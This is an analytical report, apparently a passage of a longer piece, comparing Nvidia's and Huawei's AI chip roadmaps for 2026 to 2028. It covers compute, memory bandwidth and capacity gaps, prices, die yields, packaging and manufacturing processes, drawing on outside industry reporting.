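Nvidia's original design for Rubin Ultra put four compute dies and 16 stacks of memory in one package, compared with two dies and eight stacks in Rubin. At GTC in March 2026, Nvidia showed Rubin Ultra in Kyber, a 144-package rack that would succeed its 72-package Oberon design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes the chip shown there as a 2027 product with four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM4E, a faster successor to Rubin's HBM4.

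Doubts about the four-die design appeared within weeks. On 1 April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that manufacturing plans still assumed two dies. In June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version because it was too hard to manufacture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. The four-die chip would have doubled Rubin's performance. The Decoder, an AI news site, says the two-die version has roughly half the four-die chip's compute.

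If the reports are right, Nvidia has halved its 2027 chip, which was planned to have twice Rubin's peak speed. The 2027 chip would then be about as fast as Rubin, the 2026 chip, apart from any gain from a faster clock or a revised design. This is the most important change to either company's plan, but it rests on outside reporting, so I would not treat the two-die speeds in the table as specifications.

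Wccftech expected Nvidia to keep the announced performance anyway, by mounting four two-die packages on each board. Whether that works depends on what one counts. The Kyber prototype of 2025 had 72 blades with two packages each. The 2026 version has 36 blades with four packages each. Assuming four dies per package in the first case and two in the second:

2025 design: 72 × 2 × 4 = 576 dies

2026 design: 36 × 4 × 2 = 288 dies.

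A blade has eight dies either way, so performance per blade could stay the same. But the rack would still have half as many dies as Nvidia first planned, and each package would be half as fast.

Nvidia originally called the Kyber rack the NVL576 because it was counting dies rather than packages. Since March 2026 it has used that name for a system of eight Oberon racks with a total of 576 Rubin Ultra packages. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to build that system only in small numbers, for testing.

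### The Kyber delay and Nvidia's reply

On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber itself had slipped from 2027 to 2028. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, gives the cause as trouble with the midplane, the large circuit board that connects the rack's processors to its switches. The prototype had two of these boards. From the figures that Patel and colleagues give, each Rubin Ultra needs 72 pairs of wires for its links, and each board serves 72 chips, so

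72 × 72 = 5,184 pairs

have to cross a single board, each carrying 200 gigabits a second in both directions at once.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped its stopgap system, NVL72x2. According to The Decoder, cloud companies disliked its unusual shape and the work needed to run it. Nvidia would make up the shortfall by selling more Oberon racks.

Nvidia responded to the reported Kyber delay on 6 July by saying, "Our roadmap is intact." *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) treats this as a denial, but Tom's Hardware, which received the statement, notes that Nvidia did not clarify whether the delay was real. Nine days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

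Both accounts could be true if "roadmap" means the yearly sequence of chips. Patel and colleagues had already listed an Oberon version of Rubin Ultra in March, so the chip doesn't need Kyber to go on sale in 2027. Tu (2026) reports in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* that suppliers in Taiwan thought a late rack was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip plans. The delay would leave customers with a scale-up domain of 72 chips instead of 144 for a year.

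*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026), a report on the November results, notes that Huang has since resigned. The interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said with those results that "our roadmap is on track". Her statement is as broad as the July one and does not resolve the questions about Kyber and the missing dies.

### A smaller memory

In August, the technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 GB and 256 GB of memory because it feared it could not buy enough HBM. Some of the test versions use HBM4 instead of HBM4E, and some have fewer than the planned 16 stacks. SemiAnalysis had earlier raised the possibility of a cut in memory.

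Losing two dies would explain only part of the cut, because a package half the size, with half the stacks, would still have about 512 GB. The two versions in testing have at most half that, which is less than Rubin's 288 GB. If Nvidia sold the 192 GB version, buyers would get a third less memory per chip than in 2026, and a model that fits on two Rubins might need three Rubin Ultras.

These were tests, though, and Nvidia may well sell more than one version. It has announced 1 TB of memory for Rubin Ultra and has reportedly tested as little as 192 GB, but it has not yet published a specification.

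### Feynman

Feynman is due in 2028. Epoch AI expects TSMC to make it on A16, a 1.6 nm-class process that TSMC aims to have in production by then, and says Feynman will reportedly stack compute dies. Patel and colleagues list A16 and hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies directly, among the features Nvidia previewed at GTC 2026. They also list custom HBM, in which the chip designer can adapt the logic die at the bottom of each memory stack, and optical links in the same package as the switch chip.

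Nvidia's largest planned Feynman system, the NVL1152, would join eight Kyber racks of 144 chips each. Nvidia has not settled the details. A company blog post describes optical links between the racks, while Huang told financial analysts that the whole system would use optics. SemiAnalysis expects copper within each rack and warns that the plan is "highly likely to shift". The reported Kyber delay would bring Rubin Ultra's Kyber rack and Feynman to market in the same year.

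Nvidia has not published Feynman's speed in any number format, its memory capacity or its power use. SemiAnalysis wrote in March that "not much is known" about the chip, and Epoch AI's September comparison has to rely on Feynman's transistor density. Any ratio between Feynman and the Ascend 970 therefore compares an estimate for Nvidia's chip with a goal Huawei has set. Feynman's date also deserves some caution, because Nvidia reportedly gave up a four-die package for Rubin Ultra that was too hard to make, and Feynman combines a new process, stacked logic, custom memory and optical links in one generation.

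## The gap per chip, year by year

At the end of 2026, Nvidia's best shipping chip is 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in both FP8 and FP4, with 4.8 times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory. These ratios jump when Nvidia releases a new generation and drop when Huawei does. They are high now because Rubin reached customers this autumn and Huawei's next-generation chip, the Ascend 960DT, isn't due until early next year.

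The table uses dense peak speeds. Everything after 2026 compares chips that are only announced or estimated, and the last column is partly guesswork.

| | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chip | Rubin | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Feynman |
| Huawei's chip | 950DT | 960DT | 960DT or 960PR | 970 |
| FP4 | 17.5× | 8.8× | 8.8–17.5× (960DT), 4.4–8.8× (960PR) | 6–9× |
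| FP8 | 17.5× | 8.8× | 8.8–17.5× | 11–17× |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8× | 2× | 2–4.3× | 2.2–2.8× |
| Memory capacity | 2× | 1× | 0.7–3.6× | 0.7–3.6× |

Some of the Huawei figures used for the table are newer than those Xu gave in 2025. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), citing the technology site The Register, lists the 960PR at 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 PFLOPS in FP4, with 192 GB of memory at 2.4 TB/s. The 960PR is no faster than the 960DT at FP8, so its extra speed helps only with 4-bit work.

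The 970's goals have changed too, with FP8 speed down from 4 PFLOPS to 3.6 and FP4 speed up from 8 to 14, while memory stays at 288 GB and 14.4 TB/s. The new numbers need some caution because *Ascend 910*, a set of notes that draws mostly on Huawei's own documents, still lists only the 2025 goals for the 970. If those are right, both the FP4 and the FP8 gap at the end of 2028 would be about 10 to 15 times.

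### End of 2026

The ratio of 17.5 assumes that the Ascend 950 runs at the full speed Huawei announced. Huawei's Atlas 950 and 650E systems use slower grades of the chip, which reach 919 and 804 TFLOPS in FP8. Rubin is 19 and 22 times as fast, respectively. These slower grades also have 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB, so Rubin has three times as much.

The gap is much smaller at 16 bits, where Huawei's fastest chip is still the older 910C. Rubin's 4 PFLOPS at FP16 is 5.1 times the 910C's 781 TFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales* put the 910C at about a third of the speed of the B200, the first Blackwell chip, in the 16-bit format BF16. The 16-bit gap has therefore grown from about threefold to about fivefold in one Nvidia generation.

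These comparisons are not quite fair to the 950PR, which Huawei built for prefill, with cheaper memory. Epoch AI thinks it most resembles Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell. The two chips have the same specified 2 PFLOPS at FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but the RTX card is far from the top of Nvidia's range.

### The two halves of 2027

The compute gap halves on the day the 960DT goes on sale:

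FP4: 35 ÷ 4 = 8.75

FP8: 17.5 ÷ 2 = 8.75.

On memory bandwidth, Rubin's lead falls to a factor of two (19.2 ÷ 9.6). On capacity, the chips are level at 288 GB.

It's uncertain whether this will have happened by the middle of the year, because reports disagree about when customers can buy the first large systems built from the chip. 李 gives the second quarter for the air-cooled version and the third for the liquid-cooled one. 华尔街见闻's *华为全联接大会* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site that cites the newspaper 中国基金报, gives the third and fourth. If the later dates are right and Huawei doesn't sell the chip separately first, the 950DT will still be its best shipping chip in June 2027, and the gap will still be 17.5.

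By the end of the year, the main uncertainty is the design of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. If it has two processor dies, as SemiAnalysis reported in June, it will be about as fast as Rubin and the FP8 gap will stay near 9. Epoch AI's central estimate is a slightly faster chip, with the same amount of logic at a higher clock speed, which would reach 38 PFLOPS at FP4, or 9.5 times the 960DT. The original four-die design would put the gap back at 17.5, but Nvidia has reportedly cancelled it, so the lower end of the range is more likely.

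The 960PR, due in the third quarter, narrows the FP4 gap to a factor of 4.4 against a two-die Rubin Ultra. This is the best compute ratio Huawei can expect in 2027, but it applies only to a narrow set of jobs. The 960PR can use its FP4 speed for prefill, but because it has only an eighth of Rubin's memory bandwidth, it would be idle for most of its time in decode.

Rubin Ultra's memory bandwidth is even harder to predict than its speed. Epoch AI's central estimate is 31 TB/s, assuming eight stacks of HBM4E, with a range of 22 to 41 TB/s. The low end was Rubin's advertised bandwidth at the time. Nvidia has since cut Rubin's bandwidth to 19.2 TB/s, and Rubin Ultra could end up there too if it uses the same HBM4. It would then have twice the 960DT's bandwidth, compared with 3.2 times at Epoch AI's central estimate and 4.3 times at the top of its range.

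Huawei could even lead in memory capacity. A Rubin Ultra with 192 GB, the smallest version Nvidia has reportedly tested, would have a third less memory than the 960DT. With 256 GB it would have 11% less, and with the 1 TB that Nvidia announced it would have 3.6 times as much. Nvidia would probably keep selling the 288 GB Rubin alongside a 192 GB Rubin Ultra, so customers who cared most about capacity could get the same 288 GB from either company.

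### End of 2028

Any ratio for the end of 2028 has to start with a guess at Feynman's speed. One way to get a low figure is to assume that speed rises in line with the number of transistors over a given area. Epoch AI expects Feynman's two stacked layers of logic to provide more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, and it gives 224 million for Rubin's process:

35 × 500 ÷ 224 ≈ 78 PFLOPS at FP4.

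The high estimate for Feynman is about 122 PFLOPS, which assumes that Nvidia repeats the 3.5-fold jump it made from the GB200 to Rubin. The chip could fall below the low estimate of 78 PFLOPS because stacked dies are harder to cool, or exceed 122 if Nvidia uses a larger package. At FP8, both estimates would be half as high if Nvidia keeps its usual ratio between the formats.

Huawei last scheduled the 970 for the fourth quarter of 2028, and Nvidia has said only that Feynman is due that year, so a short delay to either chip would push it into 2029. The next table shows how such delays would change the gap. The rows without Feynman use a two-die Rubin Ultra, and the rows without the 970 use the 960PR for FP4 and either version of the 960 for FP8.

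| On sale by the end of 2028 | FP4 gap | FP8 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman and the 970 | 5.6–8.8× | 11–17× |
| The 970 but not Feynman | 2.5–2.7× | 4.9–5.3× |
| Feynman but not the 970 | 10–15× | 20–31× |
| Neither | 4.4–4.8× | 8.8–9.5× |

The FP8 gap in 2028 could be anywhere from 5 to 31 depending on two release dates, so any single figure is hard to defend. If both companies deliver on time, the gap will be between 60% and about 100% of today's. The gap is smaller at FP4 in every row because the 960PR and 970 run 4-bit work about four times as fast as 8-bit work, while Nvidia's chips run it twice as fast. Feynman could also change Nvidia's ratio.

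The Feynman bandwidth range in the table at the start of this section assumes eight memory stacks, at between Epoch AI's central estimate for Rubin Ultra and 30% above it. The upper end reflects the 30% that Nvidia says its custom memory base dies add to HBM4E. This gives 31 to 40 TB/s, or 2.2 to 2.8 times the 970's 14.4 TB/s. More stacks would raise Feynman's bandwidth. The capacity range is the same as Rubin Ultra's.

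### Which gap a customer would notice

In mid-2027, Rubin could have 8.75 times the 960DT's compute and twice its bandwidth. A model with 80 billion one-byte weights shows when each matters. To generate one token for each user in a batch, the chip reads all 80 GB of weights once and performs two operations per weight for each user, or 160 billion operations per user.

The 960DT can read the weights 120 times a second and do the arithmetic for 12,500 tokens a second (2,000 trillion ÷ 160 billion). Whichever limit it hits first sets its speed. Rubin's limits are 240 reads and about 109,000 tokens a second.

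| Users served at once | Rubin, tokens a second | 960DT, tokens a second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 120 | 2× |
| 100 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 2× |
| 200 | 48,000 | 12,500 | 3.8× |
| 500 | 109,000 | 12,500 | 8.75× |

Up to about 100 users, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and Rubin is only twice as fast. Beyond that, the 960DT reaches its compute limit, while Rubin's throughput keeps rising until about 450 users. Prefill and most training resemble the bottom row.

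The example leaves out each user's stored context, which the chip also has to read for every token. With long contexts, both chips are still limited by memory bandwidth at larger batch sizes, which favours Huawei. But an operator that wants the lowest cost per token will try to serve as many users at once as it can, which favours Nvidia.

Chinese developers' choices fit this pattern. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models, but it and other leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia for training, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Software and supply also affect these choices, so the peak ratios can't fully explain them.

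### Epoch AI's 6.75 and 17.5

In September 2026, Epoch AI put the gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950 at 6.75. That comparison went out of date within weeks, because Nvidia was already selling Rubin by late October. Epoch AI also said the gap would reach roughly 17.5 "by next year".

Two different pairs of chips give that number:

Rubin ÷ Ascend 950 = 35 ÷ 2 = 17.5

four-die Rubin Ultra ÷ Ascend 960 = 70 ÷ 4 = 17.5.

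Epoch AI doesn't say which pair of chips it compared. If it compared Rubin with the 950, the forecast has come true early and will stop being accurate when the 960DT goes on sale. If it compared Rubin Ultra with the 960, the forecast depends on the four-die chip that Nvidia has reportedly dropped. Either way, the figure of 17.5 is right for today but probably about double what the gap will be in the second half of 2027.

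Epoch AI's own model also puts Nvidia well ahead in 2028. It assumes that Rubin Ultra will be one to two times as fast as Rubin, which would make it 9 to 18 times as fast as the Ascend 960, the model's Huawei chip for that year. The central figure of 38 PFLOPS for Rubin Ultra would make it 9.5 times as fast. The model treats the 960 as a single product at 4 PFLOPS, and Epoch AI's list of systems still has the 960's SuperPoD arriving in the fourth quarter of 2027, so the comparison doesn't seem to reflect the plan Wang presented on 17 September. Replacing the 960 with the 960PR would halve the FP4 range to between 4.4 and 8.8 times.

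### Why other analysts get 5, 17 or 26

Earlier figures from Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, look very different. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, he put the gap at about five times and expected it to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. He measured it in TPP, the unit used in export law.

The figure of five is consistent with a comparison of the B300 and the Ascend 910C. At 15 PFLOPS in FP4, the B300 has a TPP of 60,000, which is 4.8 times the 910C's 12,500. Epoch AI's later figure of 6.75 also uses the B300, but compares it with the newer Ascend 950, which has a lower TPP than the 910C. Nvidia's progress therefore doesn't explain the increase.

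The figure of seventeen probably compares a four-die Rubin Ultra with the Ascend 960:

Rubin Ultra: 35,000 TFLOPS × 8 bits = 280,000

Ascend 960: 2,000 TFLOPS × 8 bits = 16,000

280,000 ÷ 16,000 = 17.5.

So McGuire's forecast depended on the same chip as one of the two ways to reach Epoch AI's forecast. With a two-die Rubin Ultra, the same calculation gives about 9.

*AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview on the policy site ChinaTalk, projects a still larger gap. It puts the gap at around 4 times at the time of the interview, but projects that Nvidia's chip for the third quarter of 2027 will have 26 times the performance of Huawei's chip for that year. If Huawei's chip is the 960, at 4 PFLOPS in FP4, Nvidia's would need 104 PFLOPS. That is close to double Rubin's sparse rating of 50 PFLOPS, which assumes the chip can skip zeros. The 26 therefore most likely compares the same two chips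 as McGuire's 17, but uses a sparse speed for Nvidia and a dense one for Huawei. With dense speeds for both, the ratio would be 17.5.

The size of the gap depends on the unit. At the end of 2026, Nvidia leads by a factor of 5.1 at FP16, 11 in TPP and 17.5 at FP8. The TPP ratio is 11 because the rule uses each chip's highest-scoring format, and Huawei's highest score still belongs to the 910C. The 960PR will pass that score, since its 8 PFLOPS at FP4 gives a TPP of 32,000, twice the 960DT's. By McGuire's measure, Rubin's lead would then be 4.4, even though Huawei's FP8 speed would only have doubled.

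Convequity took a more favourable view of Huawei's 2025 plan in its investor newsletter *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*. It expected the 950 to match Hopper (Nvidia's H100 generation), the 960 to match Blackwell, and the 970 to aim beyond Rubin. The first two predictions are roughly right on memory bandwidth, since the 950DT has a little more than the H100 and the 960DT has more than Blackwell's 8 TB/s. But the 950 has half the H100's FP8 speed, and the 960DT has about 40% of Blackwell's. The 970 falls short of Rubin, with 75% of its bandwidth and 40% of its FP4 speed.

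Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, says that "the effective gap is narrowing". He credits larger multi-die packages, optical networking, rack-level design and the joint design of hardware and software. His claim is mainly about complete systems, so it can be true while the gap per chip grows, as it did this autumn.

### Years of lag

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. It reasons that the 970, due in late 2028, will be the first Ascend to come close to the B200, which arrived in late 2024. The 970's original FP4 target of 8 PFLOPS was close to the 10 PFLOPS of the B200's rack version.

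The revised plan splits this single lag into several. The table finds the first Nvidia chip that matched each Ascend on a given measure.

| Ascend chip | Measure | First Nvidia chip to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, end of 2026 | 1 PFLOPS at FP8 | H100, 2022 | about 4 years |
| 950DT | 4 TB/s | H200, 2024 | about 2.5 years |
| 960DT, first half of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS at FP8 | H100, 2022 | about 4.5 years |
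| 960DT | 9.6 TB/s | Rubin, autumn 2026 | under 1 year |
| 960DT | 288 GB | B300, 2025 | under 2 years |
| 960PR, third quarter of 2027 | 8 PFLOPS at FP4 | B200, late 2024 | under 3 years |
| 970, end of 2028 | 3.6 PFLOPS at FP8 | B200, late 2024 | about 4 years |
| 970 | 14 PFLOPS at FP4 | B300, 2025 | about 3 years |
| 970 | 14.4 TB/s | Rubin, autumn 2026 | about 2 years |

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag holds up for arithmetic, where Huawei stays four years or slightly more behind at FP8 and about three at FP4. The estimate is too long for memory bandwidth, where the 960DT should be less than a year behind. That lag is so short partly because Nvidia went from 8 TB/s with Blackwell in 2024 straight to 19.2 TB/s with Rubin, and never sold a chip near the 960DT's 9.6 TB/s. The 960DT therefore counts as level with Rubin, even though it has only 20% more bandwidth than Blackwell and half as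 much as Rubin.

The same problem affects the top row in the other direction, where four years understates Huawei's lag because the H100 was already twice as fast as the 950DT in 2022. The 960DT gives a cleaner comparison because it only just matches the H100 (2,000 TFLOPS against 1,979). The ChinaTalk interview expected that match in the fourth quarter of 2027 and concluded that Huawei would be five years behind. McGuire gave the same date for the first Ascend to beat the H200, which is as fast as the H100. If Huawei has the 960DT ready by March 2027, it will have cut about nine months from that five-year lag.

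Huawei may not keep gaining on Nvidia. ServerNews lists the Ascend 980, planned for 2029, at 28 PFLOPS in FP4 and 7.2 in FP8. Rubin already has 35 PFLOPS in FP4 and 17.5 in FP8, so Huawei would still be about three years behind after two more generations. The 980 is much stronger in memory, with a planned 384 GB and 38.4 TB/s, twice Rubin's bandwidth.

### Speed and bandwidth per dollar

Huawei compares better with Nvidia when price is included, but the prices are uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and Huawei's 950DT $20,000, though it found no authoritative price for the 950DT. As a rough check, *Ascend 910* gives a price of $8.2 million for Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, or about $21,400 per chip including its share of the networking, so $20,000 for the newer chip alone is plausible.

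At Epoch AI's prices, the B300 provides 0.34 TFLOPS at FP4 for each dollar and the 950DT provides 0.10, a gap of 3.4. Bandwidth per dollar is a tie:

B300: 8,000 GB/s ÷ $40,000 = 0.2 GB/s per dollar

950DT: 4,000 GB/s ÷ $20,000 = 0.2 GB/s per dollar.

The tie in bandwidth per dollar may already be out of date. The Straits Times reported in September that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. If $20,000 was the price before that increase, the chip now costs $32,000. Nvidia's lead in FP4 per dollar would then grow to 5.4 times, and it would have 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. If $20,000 already includes the increase, the earlier ratios still hold.

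Nvidia has been raising prices too, and the same newspaper reported that its customers had been told to expect increases of more than 15%. A B300 at $46,000 would still provide 4.7 times as much FP4 compute per dollar as a 950DT at $32,000, and 1.4 times as much bandwidth per dollar.

The B300 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. Rubin has 4.8 times the 950DT's bandwidth, so it gives more bandwidth per dollar unless it costs more than 4.8 times as much. With the 950DT at $20,000, Rubin's break-even price is $96,000. The 960DT would give more bandwidth per dollar than Rubin if Rubin costs more than twice as much, but more FP8 or FP4 compute per dollar only if Rubin costs more than 8.75 times as much.

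Buyers in China mostly can't make this choice, because Nvidia's most advanced chips aren't directly available there. For them, the 60% increase reflects how scarce Ascends are more than how they compare with a B300. The ratios per dollar matter more in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, which Huawei is exploring as markets.

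## Why the gap per chip persists: transistors, packaging and memory

Huawei plans to make its chips about four times as fast between the Ascend 950 and the 970, but over those years its manufacturer, SMIC, will probably fit only about 20% more transistors into a given area. Most of the gain therefore has to come from putting more silicon in each package, which gets harder as packages grow. Nvidia can enlarge its packages too, and it starts from a process twice as dense. It also reportedly plans to stack processor dies two years before Huawei does.

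### Four gains that multiply

A designer can fit more arithmetic into a chip by using denser transistors, larger dies, more dies side by side, or dies stacked in layers. The gains multiply:

transistors per package = transistors per mm² × area of each die × dies per layer × layers.

Raising the first three by half each gives 1.5³, or about 3.4 times as many transistors. A second layer would double that to 6.75.

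Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The Ascend 950 uses SMIC's N+3, at about 113 million, and has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each. If Rubin's two dies are close to the 850 mm² limit, its advantage in transistors is

density: 224 ÷ 113 ≈ 2.0

area: 1,700 ÷ 800 ≈ 2.1

together: about 4.2.

Rubin is 17.5 times as fast at FP8, so another factor of about 4.2 has to come from clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units. At FP16 Rubin is 7.3 times as fast as the 950DT, and the same calculation leaves a factor of only 1.7. Most of the unexplained factor at FP8 therefore seems to come from Nvidia widening its matrix units for short formats. Huawei could do the same on its existing process, though wider units only help if the memory can supply data fast enough. The 960PR's high FP4 speed suggests that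 Huawei has started to widen its units.

### Density without extreme ultraviolet light

SMIC's machines use deep ultraviolet light, which can't draw the finest lines in one exposure. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports a teardown of the Kirin 9030, the Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints guide lines 128 nm apart, then doubles their number twice by coating and etching, which leaves lines 32 nm apart. Every extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

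With these methods SMIC reaches 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, a process several generations old. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the next version, N+4, could reach 137.8 million, which is where the 20% comes from. N+4 is a theoretical design that combines several changes, each of which looks feasible, but together they would make it a harder step than N+3 was. A later N+5 could reach 163.6 million by moving power wiring to the back of the wafer.

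Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. Feynman is expected to use TSMC's A16 process, which TSMC plans to follow with the 1.4 nm-class A14 by 2029. China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

### How much silicon the 970 needs

According to Epoch AI, Huawei uses N+3 for both the 950 and the 960 and will probably move to N+4 for the 970. The 960's doubling therefore gets no help from density, and the 970 gets a factor of 1.2. If the speed per transistor stays the same, the 970 needs

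4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times the 950's logic area, or about 2,700 mm².

Huawei has reportedly revised its FP8 goal to 3.6 PFLOPS, which lowers this figure to about 2,400 mm². With either goal, the 970 would have about 1.5 times as much logic silicon as Rubin but less than a quarter of its FP8 speed.

I think Huawei will need somewhat less than that, because speed per transistor can also rise. If it doubled the FP8 width of each core without adding area, 1,200 to 1,350 mm² would be enough. But wider units take up area, so the real requirement probably lies between the two estimates. The revised FP4 goal of 14 PFLOPS, seven times the 950's speed, certainly depends on new circuitry as well as more silicon.

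### Why large dies are expensive

Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of dies with no defects is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI works through an example with a 137 mm² phone chip and an assumed yield of 70%. That implies D ≈ 0.0026, or about one defect for every 384 mm². The table applies the same defect density to larger dies. It ignores the partial dies at the edge of a 300 mm wafer.

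| Die area | Share without defects | Dies per wafer | Good dies | Working silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 35% | 177 | 62 | 25,000 mm² |
| 665 mm² | 18% | 106 | 19 | 12,500 mm² |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 88 | 11 | 8,800 mm² |

At 400 mm², a wafer gives nearly three times as much working silicon as it does at 800 mm².

This probably explains why the 950's dies are so small. Epoch AI reports that the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Huawei also relies much more on SMIC for the new dies. In the example, cutting the logic area in each package by 40% raises the number of packages per wafer from about 9 to 31.

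The 70% is an assumption, so SMIC's actual yields could be quite different. Huawei can also sell dies with faults. The slowest 950 grade has 28 active cores and the fastest has 36, which would allow for four broken cores per die. If every defect disabled one core and nothing else, nearly all the 400 mm² dies would be usable. Some defects will hit parts the die needs to work, so the usable share should be between 35% and nearly all.

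### Larger packages

To get 2,400 mm² of logic from 400 mm² dies, Huawei would need to put six in one package. The dies would have to exchange data across the gaps between them, and each additional part is another chance for assembly to fail. If each part has a 98% chance of being attached correctly, a package with two logic dies and four memory stacks succeeds 0.98⁶ = 89% of the time, while one with six logic dies and eight stacks succeeds 0.98¹⁴ = 75% of the time. Each failure of the larger package also wastes more working chips.

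Nvidia has similar problems at a larger scale. It reportedly cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra because the package was too hard to make, even with TSMC's help. Huawei's plan for 2028 probably depends on the same kind of package.

TSMC plans to raise its maximum package size from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028, according to Epoch AI. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, roughly 850 mm², so 14 reticles is about 12,000 mm² for logic and memory combined. China is stronger in packaging than in lithography, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. It is still uncertain whether they can build very large AI packages at good yields.

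### What 14.4 TB/s requires

The relevant HBM generations, from slowest to fastest, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. Epoch AI says Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. It infers from the 970's planned bandwidth that Huawei expects its suppliers to reach a level between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028.

Dividing each chip's bandwidth by its number of stacks shows how large a step that is. The stack counts for the 960DT and 970 are assumptions. The 950DT has 144 GB across four memory sites, so twice that capacity would take eight sites of the same size. Rubin's row uses Nvidia's final figure of 19.2 TB/s. The 22 TB/s Nvidia advertised earlier would be about 2.8 TB/s per stack.

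| Chip | Stacks | Total bandwidth | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 8 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 | 4 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (HBM3E) | 8 | 8 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | 8 (assumed) | 9.6 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 8 (assumed) | 14.4 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin (HBM4, final specification) | 8 | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |

On these assumptions, the 960DT mostly needs more stacks of roughly the 950DT's speed. The 970 needs each stack to be 50% faster than the 960DT's. Huawei could avoid that by using twelve 24 GB stacks at 1.2 TB/s, which would also give 288 GB. But the package would have to be even larger, and it would use more of the memory stacks that Huawei already struggles to get.

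Geometry also limits memory connections, because HBM sits along the edges of the logic. Doubling the side of a square die gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory connections. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, Tingbo He (2026), who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, calls this the main reason AI chips will eventually have to put memory directly on top of logic. Nvidia's custom HBM is a smaller fix that moves some memory-control circuitry off the processor die. Nvidia says this frees 25% more area for compute.

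### Is the 950PR's memory HBM?

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, is more likely to resemble LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops, than HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. The timing also fits, since CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could supply LPDDR in volume in early 2026 but made very little HBM. Huawei's 2025 announcement had led some reporters, including Zuhair in *Huawei Showcases Its 'Highly Competitive' AI Chip Roadmap*, to describe HiBL 1.0 as in-house HBM.

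The 950PR's two speed grades also suggest that its memory may not be HBM. The slower grade has 16 GB less memory and 0.2 TB/s less bandwidth, as we would expect if Huawei had left out or disabled one module of that size and speed. The 910C's 16 GB stacks, mostly older HBM2E, each provide 0.4 TB/s, twice as much. This isn't proof, because CXMT could have designed a custom memory between LPDDR and HBM, a possibility that Epoch AI also raises. Whether the memory counts as HBM makes little difference for prefill.

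### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term answer is to stack logic in layers. In May 2026 it presented the Tau law, named after the Greek letter engineers use for a delay. The law measures progress by how long data takes to move and be processed, at every level from the transistor to the data centre, instead of by transistor size. LogicFolding applies this inside a chip by splitting a block of logic across two layers of silicon joined face to face, so that a signal can take a short vertical connection instead of a long wire across the die.

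Hybrid bonding joins the layers by fusing their copper pads without solder. In the first product the pads are 1.5 micrometres apart, and the chip has about 50 million vertical connections, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026).

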